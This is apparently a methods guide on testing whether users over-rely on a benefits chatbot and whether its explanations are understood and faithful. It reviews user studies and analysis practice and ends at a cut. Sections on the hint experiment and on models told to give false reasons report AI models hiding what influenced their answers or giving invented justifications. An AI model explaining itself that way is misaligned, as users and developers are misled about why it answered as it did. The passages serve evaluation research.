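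The gap between the two acceptance rates is more informative. Participants accepted 85% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones, a gap of 27 percentage points. If the team then adds a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, and the rates fall to 75% and 48%, over-reliance has fallen but the gap is the same. People have become more cautious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

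These percentages are rough. If the correlation between one person's decisions were 0.3, the 36 decisions about wrong answers would be worth only about 22 independent ones, by the formula for effective sample size. The true rate of over-reliance for these three errors could then be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Other errors could give a different rate, so each error is worth counting separately. If 5 participants accepted the answer about the lodger, 6 accepted the outdated limit and 10 accepted the answer with no deadline, the team would know to discuss the answer with no deadline first.

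The choice of questions can also distort the comparison. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. When participants saw only a bare answer, they accepted 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones, because the wrong ones seemed more plausible. A team with enough participants can prepare a right and a wrong answer to every question and show each answer to half of them.

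Eight answers at four minutes each take 32 minutes, which is most of the task time in a one-hour session. Teams that also want to watch people ask their own questions will need a second session.

### PaperTrail: less trust, but no more editing

People may trust a tool less and still use its output as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, an interface for asking questions about scholarly papers. It splits a model's answer into claims, matches each one to evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and omissions. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface with source links for another. In each task, they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word AI-written text about research on Mars missions.

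Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). Reliance was the share of the text that participants left unedited, ignoring common words such as "the". Someone who changed 54 words out of 200 would score 0.73. Average reliance was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.313).

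This measure can't separate over-reliance from appropriate reliance, because the researchers didn't plant errors or count how many mistakes remained after editing. One participant made no edits but asked several questions to verify the text. The formula gives this person the maximum reliance score, the same as someone who never read the text. PaperTrail might have helped people correct the right sentences without changing how much they edited, and this measure would not have shown that improvement.

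The fall in trust is ambiguous too. Participants found PaperTrail significantly harder to use, and those who found it harder tended to trust the model less. Although the questionnaire covered only the model, some of the lost trust may have reflected annoyance with a slow, cluttered interface. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 participants, including some who had rushed through the tasks without using the interface and who may have been among the most reliant.

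The participants' comments help explain why they edited so little. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one said it had made them depend on the AI more and check less than they otherwise would have. Another had not read any of the papers and thought the text was "close enough" for the task. If these accounts are right, displaying evidence better won't change much unless people also have time to use it.

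### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Explanations should help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this by giving high-school graduates problems they would struggle to solve themselves, taken from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

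Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer that a model wrote afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) | Found the explanation helpful |
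|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 72.4% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports the same judgements as precision and recall. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Many studies publish only these two figures, but when half the answers are right, they are enough to work out over-reliance:

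wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 / precision − 1)

For the group that saw only the answer, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, so the share of wrong answers they accepted works out to about 53% (0.609 × (1 / 0.533 − 1)). With traces, recall was 76.0%, and the same formula gives 55%. The share was 58% with the one-sided argument and 47% with arguments on both sides. The paper's two sets of figures differ slightly, but in both, traces led people to accept many more right answers and hardly changed how many wrong ones they accepted.

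Palod and colleagues' results don't fit one of their main claims, that traces and one-sided arguments "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided argument, 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for arguments on both sides. A footnote acknowledges this and suggests that people with little knowledge of the subject can't judge a bare answer. That may be so, but it doesn't support the claim that explanations increased false trust.

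The abstract also says that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap was 21 points for both those arguments and traces, and people in both groups judged about 60% of the answers correctly.

The significance tests compare each of the other conditions with the two-sided arguments, so they don't test whether traces differ from the answer alone. Two of the 12 tests of people's judgements were significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with the two-sided ones (p = 0.017), and people who saw only the answer judged fewer answers correctly than those who saw both sides (p = 0.032). Neither result would pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which for 12 tests requires a p-value below about 0.004.

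The missing comparison can be estimated by dividing the paper's odds ratios. The odds of accepting a right answer were about 2.2 times as high with traces as with the answer alone, while the odds of accepting a wrong answer were the same. The increase for right answers is uncertain, with a simple 95% interval of about 2 to 28 percentage points. The interval would be wider if it accounted for each person judging several answers.

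The study therefore gives some reason to avoid one-sided arguments, but little reason to think that traces mislead people. People who saw the one-sided argument accepted the most wrong answers, yet it had the highest helpfulness rating. If the team had chosen an explanation by asking users which they found helpful, it would probably have chosen the one-sided argument.

Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, and a tool ready for release should do much better. Suppose the benefits chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and people behave as they did in the study. Over 1,000 answers, replacing a one-sided argument with arguments on both sides would prevent about 6 acceptances of wrong answers, but lead people to reject about 60 more right ones. This could be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer would make someone lose their home, while rejecting a right one would only mean making a phone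 call. The false-trust measure also depends on the share of wrong answers. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the measure would fall from about 47% to under 5% for people who saw only the answer, even though they would be just as likely to accept a wrong one. Evaluators should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

### From sixteen sessions to an experiment

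Before their experiment, Kim and colleagues held think-aloud sessions in which sixteen people each used ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions. Its first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those, with an average confidence of about 6 out of 7. These results were enough to show that over-reliance was worth studying and under-reliance was less of a concern.

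The recordings also suggested that checking sources might help users catch ChatGPT's errors. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from each square to the next. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources. Across all the sessions, participants gave a correct answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had looked at sources. Follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong, helped little. Participants who tried them kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19.

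In the experiment, adding sources to a wrong answer that had no explanation reduced acceptance from 78% to 68%. When the answer had both sources and an explanation, acceptance was 77%. Sources helped less than the sessions might have suggested, probably because people in the sessions often had to ask for sources and so already intended to check. Participants in the experiment saw sources whether or not they wanted them, and left most unopened.

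### Reasons that rates don't show

At the end of the experiment, participants explained in writing when they had disagreed with the AI. Forty-five said they did so when the sources contradicted it, 19 when it contradicted itself, 29 when there were no sources, and 28 when there was no explanation. The first two groups were responding to evidence about the answer, while the other two were responding to how the tool presented it and would have rejected a right answer for the same reason. Acceptance rates don't distinguish between these reasons when the rejected answer was wrong.

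Interviews can uncover such differences among the 10 claimants who accepted the answer with no deadline. As with other questions about reasons, the researcher should wait until the tasks are finished, here all eight decisions. It also helps to replay the recording and ask "What made you go with this one?" about right answers as well as wrong ones, before revealing which were which. The 10 claimants might give these reasons:

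- Four didn't know that appeals have deadlines, so the answer should state the deadline prominently.
- Three took the link to a government page as proof without opening it. The chatbot could quote the relevant rule next to the link.
- Two would have phoned the benefits office before doing anything. They accepted the answer only in the session, so the team should find out whether the office would tell them about the deadline.
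- One assumed that a researcher from the city wouldn't show people a wrong answer. That is an effect of the session, and says little about the chatbot.

However, people don't always know why they trusted something. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, confident wording made participants less likely to report errors, but few people would give an answer's tone as their reason for believing it. The team should treat each reason participants give as a hypothesis. If three claimants say that the link convinced them, the team can show the next group the same wrong answer without the link. If that group accepts the answer just as often, the link probably wasn't the reason.

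## Checking whether explanations are understood and true

Suppose the benefits chatbot tells a claimant that he can get help with his rent "because your income is below the limit". A team can ask four questions about that explanation, and answering them requires different kinds of evidence.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is it clear? | Ask the claimant which parts confuse him |
| Is it useful for the task? | Ask or watch what it helps him do |
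| Has he understood it? | Give him a task that requires understanding |
| Is it faithful? | Run technical tests on the model |

*Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist* (Nelen, 2024) describes a tool that shows, among other things, which words influenced a language model's output. Data scientists who tried it found that it helped them understand the model but didn't give them the insights they needed to improve its accuracy.

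Users are good judges of whether an explanation is clear and useful. In *Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025), seven people each made ten invented loan applications to an AI system that explained some of its decisions. One participant understood that income counted for more than sex but not by how much, so a designer would know what to add. Another complained that an explanation "didn't reflect what the system actually did", which Sunny classified as a comment on correctness. Participants had some grounds for such complaints because they could change the income and watch the decision change. But they couldn't see how the system had reached a decision, so an explanation that matched the results they saw could still have been false.

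### Why people overrate their understanding

People tend to think they understand how things work more deeply than they do. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method, in which participants first rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

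Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using an AI system. Participants played private lenders on a website where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with colours marking how much each detail, such as credit history, had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants explored the table, described in writing how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw their results. Forty people did this with a moderator on a video call, and 107 did it alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage:

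| Stage | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting its output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People working alone ended up less confident than they were before seeing any explanation. Writing a description of the model had hardly affected them, perhaps because they put in less effort. They explored the explanations for an average of 3.8 minutes, versus 9.8 minutes for those with a moderator. Teams running this kind of test online should therefore show people their results rather than rely on the writing task alone.

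On average, participants got 2.85 of the eight predictions right with a moderator and 2.66 alone, compared with about 1.9 from guessing. All participants saw explanations before the test, so the study can't show how much the explanations taught them. The test was also hard, and Chromik and colleagues think people will probably never be able to predict such complex models correctly. More worryingly, people felt they understood the model until they saw their scores.

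A fall in participants' ratings of their own understanding isn't a precise measure of misunderstanding. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers these ratings, so part of the fall may be general modesty. Participants' right and wrong answers are therefore better evidence than their self-ratings.

### Three tasks that test understanding

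The team can ask claimants to restate the chatbot's explanation in their own words, predict how the chatbot would answer a changed question, and say when it would fail.

Asking people to explain the chatbot in their own words can show whether they understand it, but "How does the chatbot work?" is too ambiguous a question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, and the question could mean either. A claimant might reply that you type something and it answers. A better prompt is "Your neighbour got a different answer. Tell her what the chatbot based yours on." The team should list the points it hopes to hear beforehand, such as that the chatbot has only the information the claimant has typed. A claimant who thinks it has looked up his file will assume that it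 already has details about his lodger.

**Predicting a changed answer.** The researcher changes one fact, for example by saying that the claimant's sister has moved in, and asks the claimant to predict the chatbot's new answer. The chatbot's answers vary, so the team should run each changed question perhaps 20 times in advance and use only those that nearly always get the same answer. Some claimants will predict correctly because they know the benefit rules, not because they understand the chatbot, so at least one question should be about a case where the chatbot is known to get the rules wrong.

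Guessing also matters here. With four questions and three possible answers to each, someone who guesses gets 1.3 right on average. The chance of getting three or more right is

4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁴ ≈ 0.11

so among 12 people who understood nothing, one or two would probably still look as if they had.

A good final question is "What could you ask the chatbot about your rent that it would probably get wrong?" The researcher can compare the answers with errors that experts have found. A claimant who says the chatbot might not know about last month's rule change has understood one of its limits, while one who says only that computers make mistakes may have understood nothing about this particular tool.

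To find out whether the explanation helped, the team can give half the participants the same answer without it. All three tasks should come after any test of reliance, because they make people think harder about the tool. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 85% of participants with a moderator said the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding, which means they were no longer typical users.

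### Explanations that say nothing

People may feel they understand an explanation that has almost no content, as an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues suggested long before chatbots. A researcher asked people at a library copier if they could go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the researcher said they had to make copies, which explains nothing.

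In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten were given real ones, for instance that the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs. The app recommended a salad for lunch to everyone.

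| Participants who... | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in trust between no explanation and an empty one is too large to put down to chance, even with such small groups, but the difference in salad choices isn't. The empty explanations also had some content, since one included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. All four people in the empty-explanation group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

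Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with empty ones, as well as with no explanation. This would take the benefits team little effort. If claimants find "You qualify because you meet the conditions" as helpful as the sentence about income, the team can learn little from their approval about what the real explanation contains.

Poor explanations don't always persuade people. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy in Intelligent Systems* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which explanations that made little sense to people led them to underestimate the system's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus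 explanations. Participants tended to rely on their own intuitions, which most people have more of for pop songs than for housing benefit.

### False explanations read one at a time

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who were choosing headlines with an AI assistant. The assistant's suggestions came with different kinds of explanation, and for some suggestions the researchers had told the model to give a false reason. People first rated each response separately, then ranked groups of responses by how much they trusted them.

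In the separate ratings, trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and didn't differ significantly between the kinds of explanation (p = 0.60). In the rankings, people placed the false explanations significantly lower than the ordinary ones. Users normally see one explanation at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to real use.

The ordinary explanations may not have been faithful either. Sharma and colleagues assumed that they reflected the model's reasoning and acknowledge this as a limitation. The experiment therefore only compares reasons the model was told to fake with reasons it gave when simply asked. People may have ranked the fake ones lower because the text was less convincing. If so, comparing explanations side by side wouldn't expose a false one that was well written.

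### The hint experiment

Testing faithfulness requires some independent evidence of what influenced the answer. Researchers can create that evidence by planting an influence themselves:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
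4. They read the model's reasoning trace in those cases and count how many acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the model acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 on two reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long trace before they answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace may still be unfaithful.

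Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't reliably more faithful.

Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and 35.5% of those that said the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. This is a concern for the benefits chatbot, because a claimant who writes "you told me yesterday that I qualify" is giving it the kind of hint that models acknowledged least often.

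These percentages depend heavily on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got 59% for DeepSeek-R1, between the 39% in the Anthropic study and Young's 74.8%. Young used more explicit hints than Anthropic and a broader definition of an acknowledgement. The model may also have changed between the studies. Young's two grading methods gave different results even on identical traces. For Qwen3.5-27B, one found acknowledgements in 68.3% of cases and the other in 98.9%. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports the further source of variation stated in its title. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only indirectly, using proxies that rest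 on different assumptions.

Chua and Evans found that a non-reasoning DeepSeek model described the hint's influence only 7% of the time, far less often than DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning traces are therefore probably more informative than the explanations older models gave.

But most users never see the full trace. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary. Young searched the traces and final answers for words that referred to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is crude, but its flaws are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A developer could therefore find an influence in the traces that a claimant reading only the answer would miss.

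The models Young tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better or worse. The experiment also tests only whether models mention a planted hint. A model that mentions it could still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning.

### Testing the chatbot's own explanations

A team can run a similar test without access to the inside of the model. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks whether the parts of a question that most affect a model's answer are the ones that its explanation mentions. For the benefits chatbot, the team would change one detail at a time and repeat each version. Suppose the original answer was "You qualify because your income is below the limit", and the results were:

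| Change to the question | "You qualify" in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Income raised above the limit | 17 |
| "I doubt I qualify" added | 6 |

The explanation would then be unfaithful because it mentions income, which makes little difference, and omits the claimant's own doubt, which makes a large difference.

If income were the only tested detail that changed the answer, the explanation would pass. That result would be less conclusive than a failure, because an untested detail might still affect the answer. The team should start with details that should not matter, such as the claimant's name, spelling or tone, because an explanation is unlikely to mention them.

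### What each format lets people check

Tools explain themselves in different formats, and each gives participants something different to examine.

| Format | What a participant can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Source link | Whether the page supports the answer | Whether the model used the page |
| Confidence statement | Very little from a single answer | Whether answers marked "90% sure" are right 90% of the time |
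| Reasoning summary | Whether the steps make sense and the personal details are right | Whether those steps produced the answer, and what the summary leaves out |
| Evidence log | Which sources the tool retrieved | How much each source influenced the answer |

Source links are the easiest explanations to test in a session, because the researcher can see whether someone opens the page and finds the income limit. People who think they already know the subject may not open the links. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved sources, some participants ignored the explanations because they thought they already knew the subject, and their trust didn't always match the quality of the answers.

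Checking a chatbot's confidence statements requires many answers that experts have already marked. If it gives 50 answers with a stated confidence of 90% and 38 are right, its real accuracy at that level is about 76%, so the stated confidence is misleading. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that language models are often overconfident, especially on specialised subjects. In another experiment they cite, accurate confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people still couldn't tell which of the "90%" answers were wrong.

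Evidence logs are the newest of these formats. Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, propose a panel that lists the sources an AI agent consulted, ranked by influence. A separate program calculates the scores, so they don't depend on the model's account of itself. The usual formula is

score = 0.4 × A + 0.3 × R + 0.2 × P + 0.1 × D

A is the similarity between the source's text and the final answer, and R is the text's average similarity to the model's reasoning steps. P is the share of those steps that the text resembles closely enough, and D is higher when fewer steps separate the source from the answer.

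In one demonstration, an agent advised a fictional mathematics student to become a policy analyst. The student's social media profile had the highest score, 0.74, which the panel labelled "High". When the researchers excluded the profile and ran the agent again, it recommended data science.

The second run is more informative than the score. No reasoning steps lay between the profile and the answer, so the program used only A and D, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The profile's similarity to the answer was 0.68, and D was automatically 1:

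0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.74

The label "High" starts at 0.70, and the profile reached that score only because of the fixed bonus for directness. Anbalagan and colleagues also state that the scores measure similarity, not cause. If last year's and this year's benefits pages share most of their wording, both will score highly, whichever one the chatbot took the limit from.

To check the ranking, the researchers removed the top source and the bottom source in turn. In all three scenarios, removing the top source changed the answer more. That is promising, but a ranking no better than chance would pass all three comparisons one time in eight. Fifty people with a background in computing also tried the panel, and 46 gave it a thumbs up when asked whether it had helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. The question combines understanding with trust, and nobody tested what the participants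 had understood. The paper itself cites Chromik and colleagues' finding that people overestimate how much they learn from explanations.

The most useful part of the proposal may be the button that lets people exclude a source and run the agent again. Several participants did this unprompted. The button gives users a simple version of the test researchers use for faithfulness, although an answer can also change between runs by chance.

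### Whether a verifiable answer is enough

Some researchers would reply that users need an answer they can verify more than a true account of how the model produced it. Fok and Weld, whose work Palod and colleagues draw on, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they help them verify the answer. The claimant wants to know whether he can get help with his rent. If the answer he gets is wrong, a faithful explanation might be that the model put too much weight on an old web page. He could do little with that, and a link to the current limit would be more useful to him.

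The experiment by Palod and colleagues gives this view some support. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly, compared with about 47% for the others. The first group needed no explanation because they could check the answer against what they knew. The comparison isn't a fair test, since the questions people knew were probably easier, but it fits the earlier finding that sources reduce over-reliance while explanations can increase it.

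The argument is weaker when there is nothing to check against. A claimant can look up an income limit, but not whether the chatbot was right to advise him to wait a month before applying. Claimants also check only one answer at a time. Suppose the chatbot encourages people with some surnames to apply and tells others, with the same income, only that they may apply. Every sentence could be accurate, and no claimant would see the difference. The team could find it by changing the names and comparing the answers.

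For everyday factual questions, a benefits team should prioritise the rule and its source over a perfectly faithful account of the model's reasoning. Faithfulness matters more when a tool recommends or decides something about a person. That person may want to challenge the real reason, whether or not the law requires anyone to give it. Faithfulness also matters to developers, who can't fix a fault if the explanation points them to the wrong cause.

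Until the team has tested faithfulness, it shouldn't put the chatbot's sentence about income under a heading such as "How I worked this out". It could instead use the heading "What the rules say", followed by the rule and a link, so that claimants can check everything the heading covers.

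## Analysing the sessions and reporting what they show

After twelve one-hour sessions with claimants, the benefits team has nearly 200 pages of transcript and a log of what each person clicked. The team has to turn these into a few findings that developers can act on, and others should be able to trace each finding back to what participants said and did.

### From raw words to a design change

The three excerpts below are invented. Each claimant has just read an answer about rent that gives last year's income limit and links to a government page with the current one.

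| Participant | Invented excerpt | What the recording shows | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | "There's a link to the government, so that'll be where they got it. I'm happy with that." | Points at the link but doesn't click | Link as proof |
| P7 | "It's the city's own thing, isn't it? They wouldn't put it up if nobody had been through it." | Ignores the link | City vouches for it; assumes a person checked |
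| P10 | "That's a lot of page. But it's the right page, so fine." | Opens the page, scrolls for 11 seconds, goes back | Right page is enough; doesn't find the limit |

The first codes should stay close to what people said. "Overtrust" would be a poor code for P3 because it is a judgement and leaves out the detail about the link.

The analyst then looks for an idea that connects the codes. All three claimants took a sign of official origin to mean that somebody had already checked the answer, so the theme could be "Someone has already checked this". "Use of links" would be a weaker choice because P7 never mentions the link. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine*, call such a heading a topic summary. It collects everything people said about a subject, even if they meant different things, whereas a theme in their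 sense captures a shared meaning.

A finding links the theme to what participants did: "Eight of 12 participants accepted the outdated limit without finding the current one. Five of the eight assumed that the city or the government had already checked the answer."

This suggests two design changes. The chatbot could show the rule and its date inside the answer, or state that a computer wrote the answer and nobody at the city has read it. Both changes still need testing with new participants, and the second might put people off correct answers.

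### Codebook or reflexive analysis

To count something, a team needs a codebook that defines each code and says what does and doesn't qualify. The entry for "finds the limit" might read: "The participant reads out or points to the current limit on the linked page. Opening the page isn't enough." Without the second sentence, analysts might disagree about whether to count P10. *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* advises teams to decide which data more than one person will code, agree on how to resolve disputes, and record every change to the codebook. Two people then code the same passages separately, and a statistic such as kappa measures how well they agree.

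In reflexive thematic analysis, developed by Braun and Clarke, analysts use their own perspective as a resource. They revise codes as they get to know the material and develop themes at the end. An agreement statistic such as kappa doesn't suit this approach because using it means assuming that each passage has a correct label that two people should find independently. If a former benefits adviser hears resignation in "I'm happy with that" and a designer hears confidence, using kappa would mean counting their disagreement as error, although it may be the most interesting thing in the transcript.

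A second reader is still useful. In *When Antibiotics Are Refused*, a study of patients and health workers in Jordan, a second researcher read six early transcripts and offered other interpretations, which the lead analyst used to question their own assumptions. The researchers did not want an agreement statistic and did not calculate one.

Braun and Clarke reviewed 20 papers that cited their work and found that all of them mixed the two approaches to some degree, for example by worrying about researcher bias in an analysis that depends on the researcher's perspective. They argue that nobody can combine them coherently, but acknowledge that others disagree. A benefits team can avoid most of this problem by using a codebook to count how many people found the limit, then doing a separate reflexive analysis of why people believed the answer.

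McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, found agreement measures such as kappa in only about one in nine qualitative papers on human-computer interaction and collaborative work, so a missing kappa isn't a sign of carelessness. A statement about the researcher's background doesn't prove quality, and *Performing Rigor* (2026) warns that such statements can become a formality that replaces an account of how the researchers interpreted their data.

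### Looking for contrary cases

Once a theme seems convincing, the analyst should try to disprove it. It helps to write the theme as a claim, such as "claimants believe the answer because it looks official", and list what would count against it. The analyst then rereads every transcript, including those that did not contribute to the theme.

Suppose P5 and P11 both opened the page and found the current limit. P5 once had to repay money after the benefits office made a mistake, and P11 says, "They've got mine wrong before." For them, the city's name was a reason to check. The team can then narrow its claim to say that official signs reassure claimants who haven't had trouble with the office. Next time, it can also recruit claimants who have.

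Three of the eight people who accepted the outdated limit don't fit the theme either. Two said only that the answer sounded right, and one would have phoned the office. The report should mention all three so that readers don't assume the theme explains every case.

### Comparing what people said with what they did

Before the tasks, the researcher asked whether participants usually check what a chatbot tells them. The team can compare their replies with the recordings:

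| | Found the current limit | Didn't find it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they usually check | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Said they usually don't | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The five people who said they check but didn't find the limit may have been honest. One may count rereading the answer as checking, and another may check medical advice but not a city website. The team can show each of them the recording and ask what they meant.

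Comparing data from different groups is less informative. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that 65% of the professionals interviewed described AI's main role in their work as helping them do a task, and 35% as doing the task for them. In Anthropic's separate analysis of conversations with its model Claude, the shares were 47% and 49%. People may have exaggerated their own part in the work, but Anthropic also notes that the two groups may differ, that some people use other tools, and that users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends. The interview figures are also shares of people, while the others are shares of tasks. Volpato and colleagues avoided much of this ambiguity by collecting diaries, chats and interviews from the same people.

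### What "8 of 12 participants" supports

Eight cases in 12 sessions are enough to show that the problem is real and worth fixing, but not how common it is. Even if the 12 were a random sample of claimants, the true share could be from about 35% to 90%, so the team couldn't safely write "most claimants". Because the team chose participants to cover particular groups, even that range understates the uncertainty.

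| Tempting wording | Wording the sessions support |
|---|---|
| "67% of users don't check the source." | "Eight of 12 participants accepted the outdated limit without finding the current one." |
| "The link makes people trust the chatbot." | "Three participants gave the link as a reason for believing the answer." |
| "Few users worry about privacy." | "Two participants brought up privacy. We didn't ask the others about it." |
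| "Screen-reader users have no problems." | "Both screen-reader users completed the tasks." |
| "The new version fixed the problem." | "Five of 12 new participants accepted the outdated limit, compared with eight of 12 before." |

The last comparison is weak evidence of an improvement. If the new version made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time.

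Findings from large samples still need careful wording. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports on interviews with 80,508 Claude users. The day after publication, the company changed "67% of people view AI positively" to "67% of interviewees expressed net positive sentiment toward AI". The change limited the claim to what Claude users expressed in an interview, whereas the original covered the world's population, including people who have never used AI or refuse to.

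### What to report

A reader who wants to judge or repeat the evaluation needs:

- the model, version, settings and developers' instructions recorded in the session logs, and the dates of the sessions
- how the team recruited and paid participants, and how many declined or dropped out
- the exact wording of tasks and questions
- which answers the team fixed in advance, with the text of every planted error
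- how the team analysed the transcripts, including contrary cases and either the codebook with agreement figures or an account of how the themes developed
- any sessions the team left out, and why
- who ran the sessions, who analysed them, who paid, and who could change the report before publication

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) report omitted sessions well in *Can AI interview?*. Their AI interviewer malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and once producing long off-topic passages. They disclosed that they had discarded that day's four AI-led interviews, and showed that leaving out the whole day didn't change their conclusions.

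*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study of feedback forms done with the online marketplace eBay, is a useful model for handling funding. Two of the four authors work for eBay, and an eBay grant supported the other two. The paper discloses this and that eBay edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. Only the outside researchers planned, ran and analysed the user tests, and they told participants so.

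Many health journals ask for COREQ, a 2007 checklist for interview and focus group studies. Braun and Clarke object that it mixes incompatible ideas of quality, and offer their own guidelines for reflexive analysis. COREQ also predates language models, so Fehring, Frings and colleagues have set out a plan to extend it to cover them (*Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, 2025).

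### Models that code transcripts

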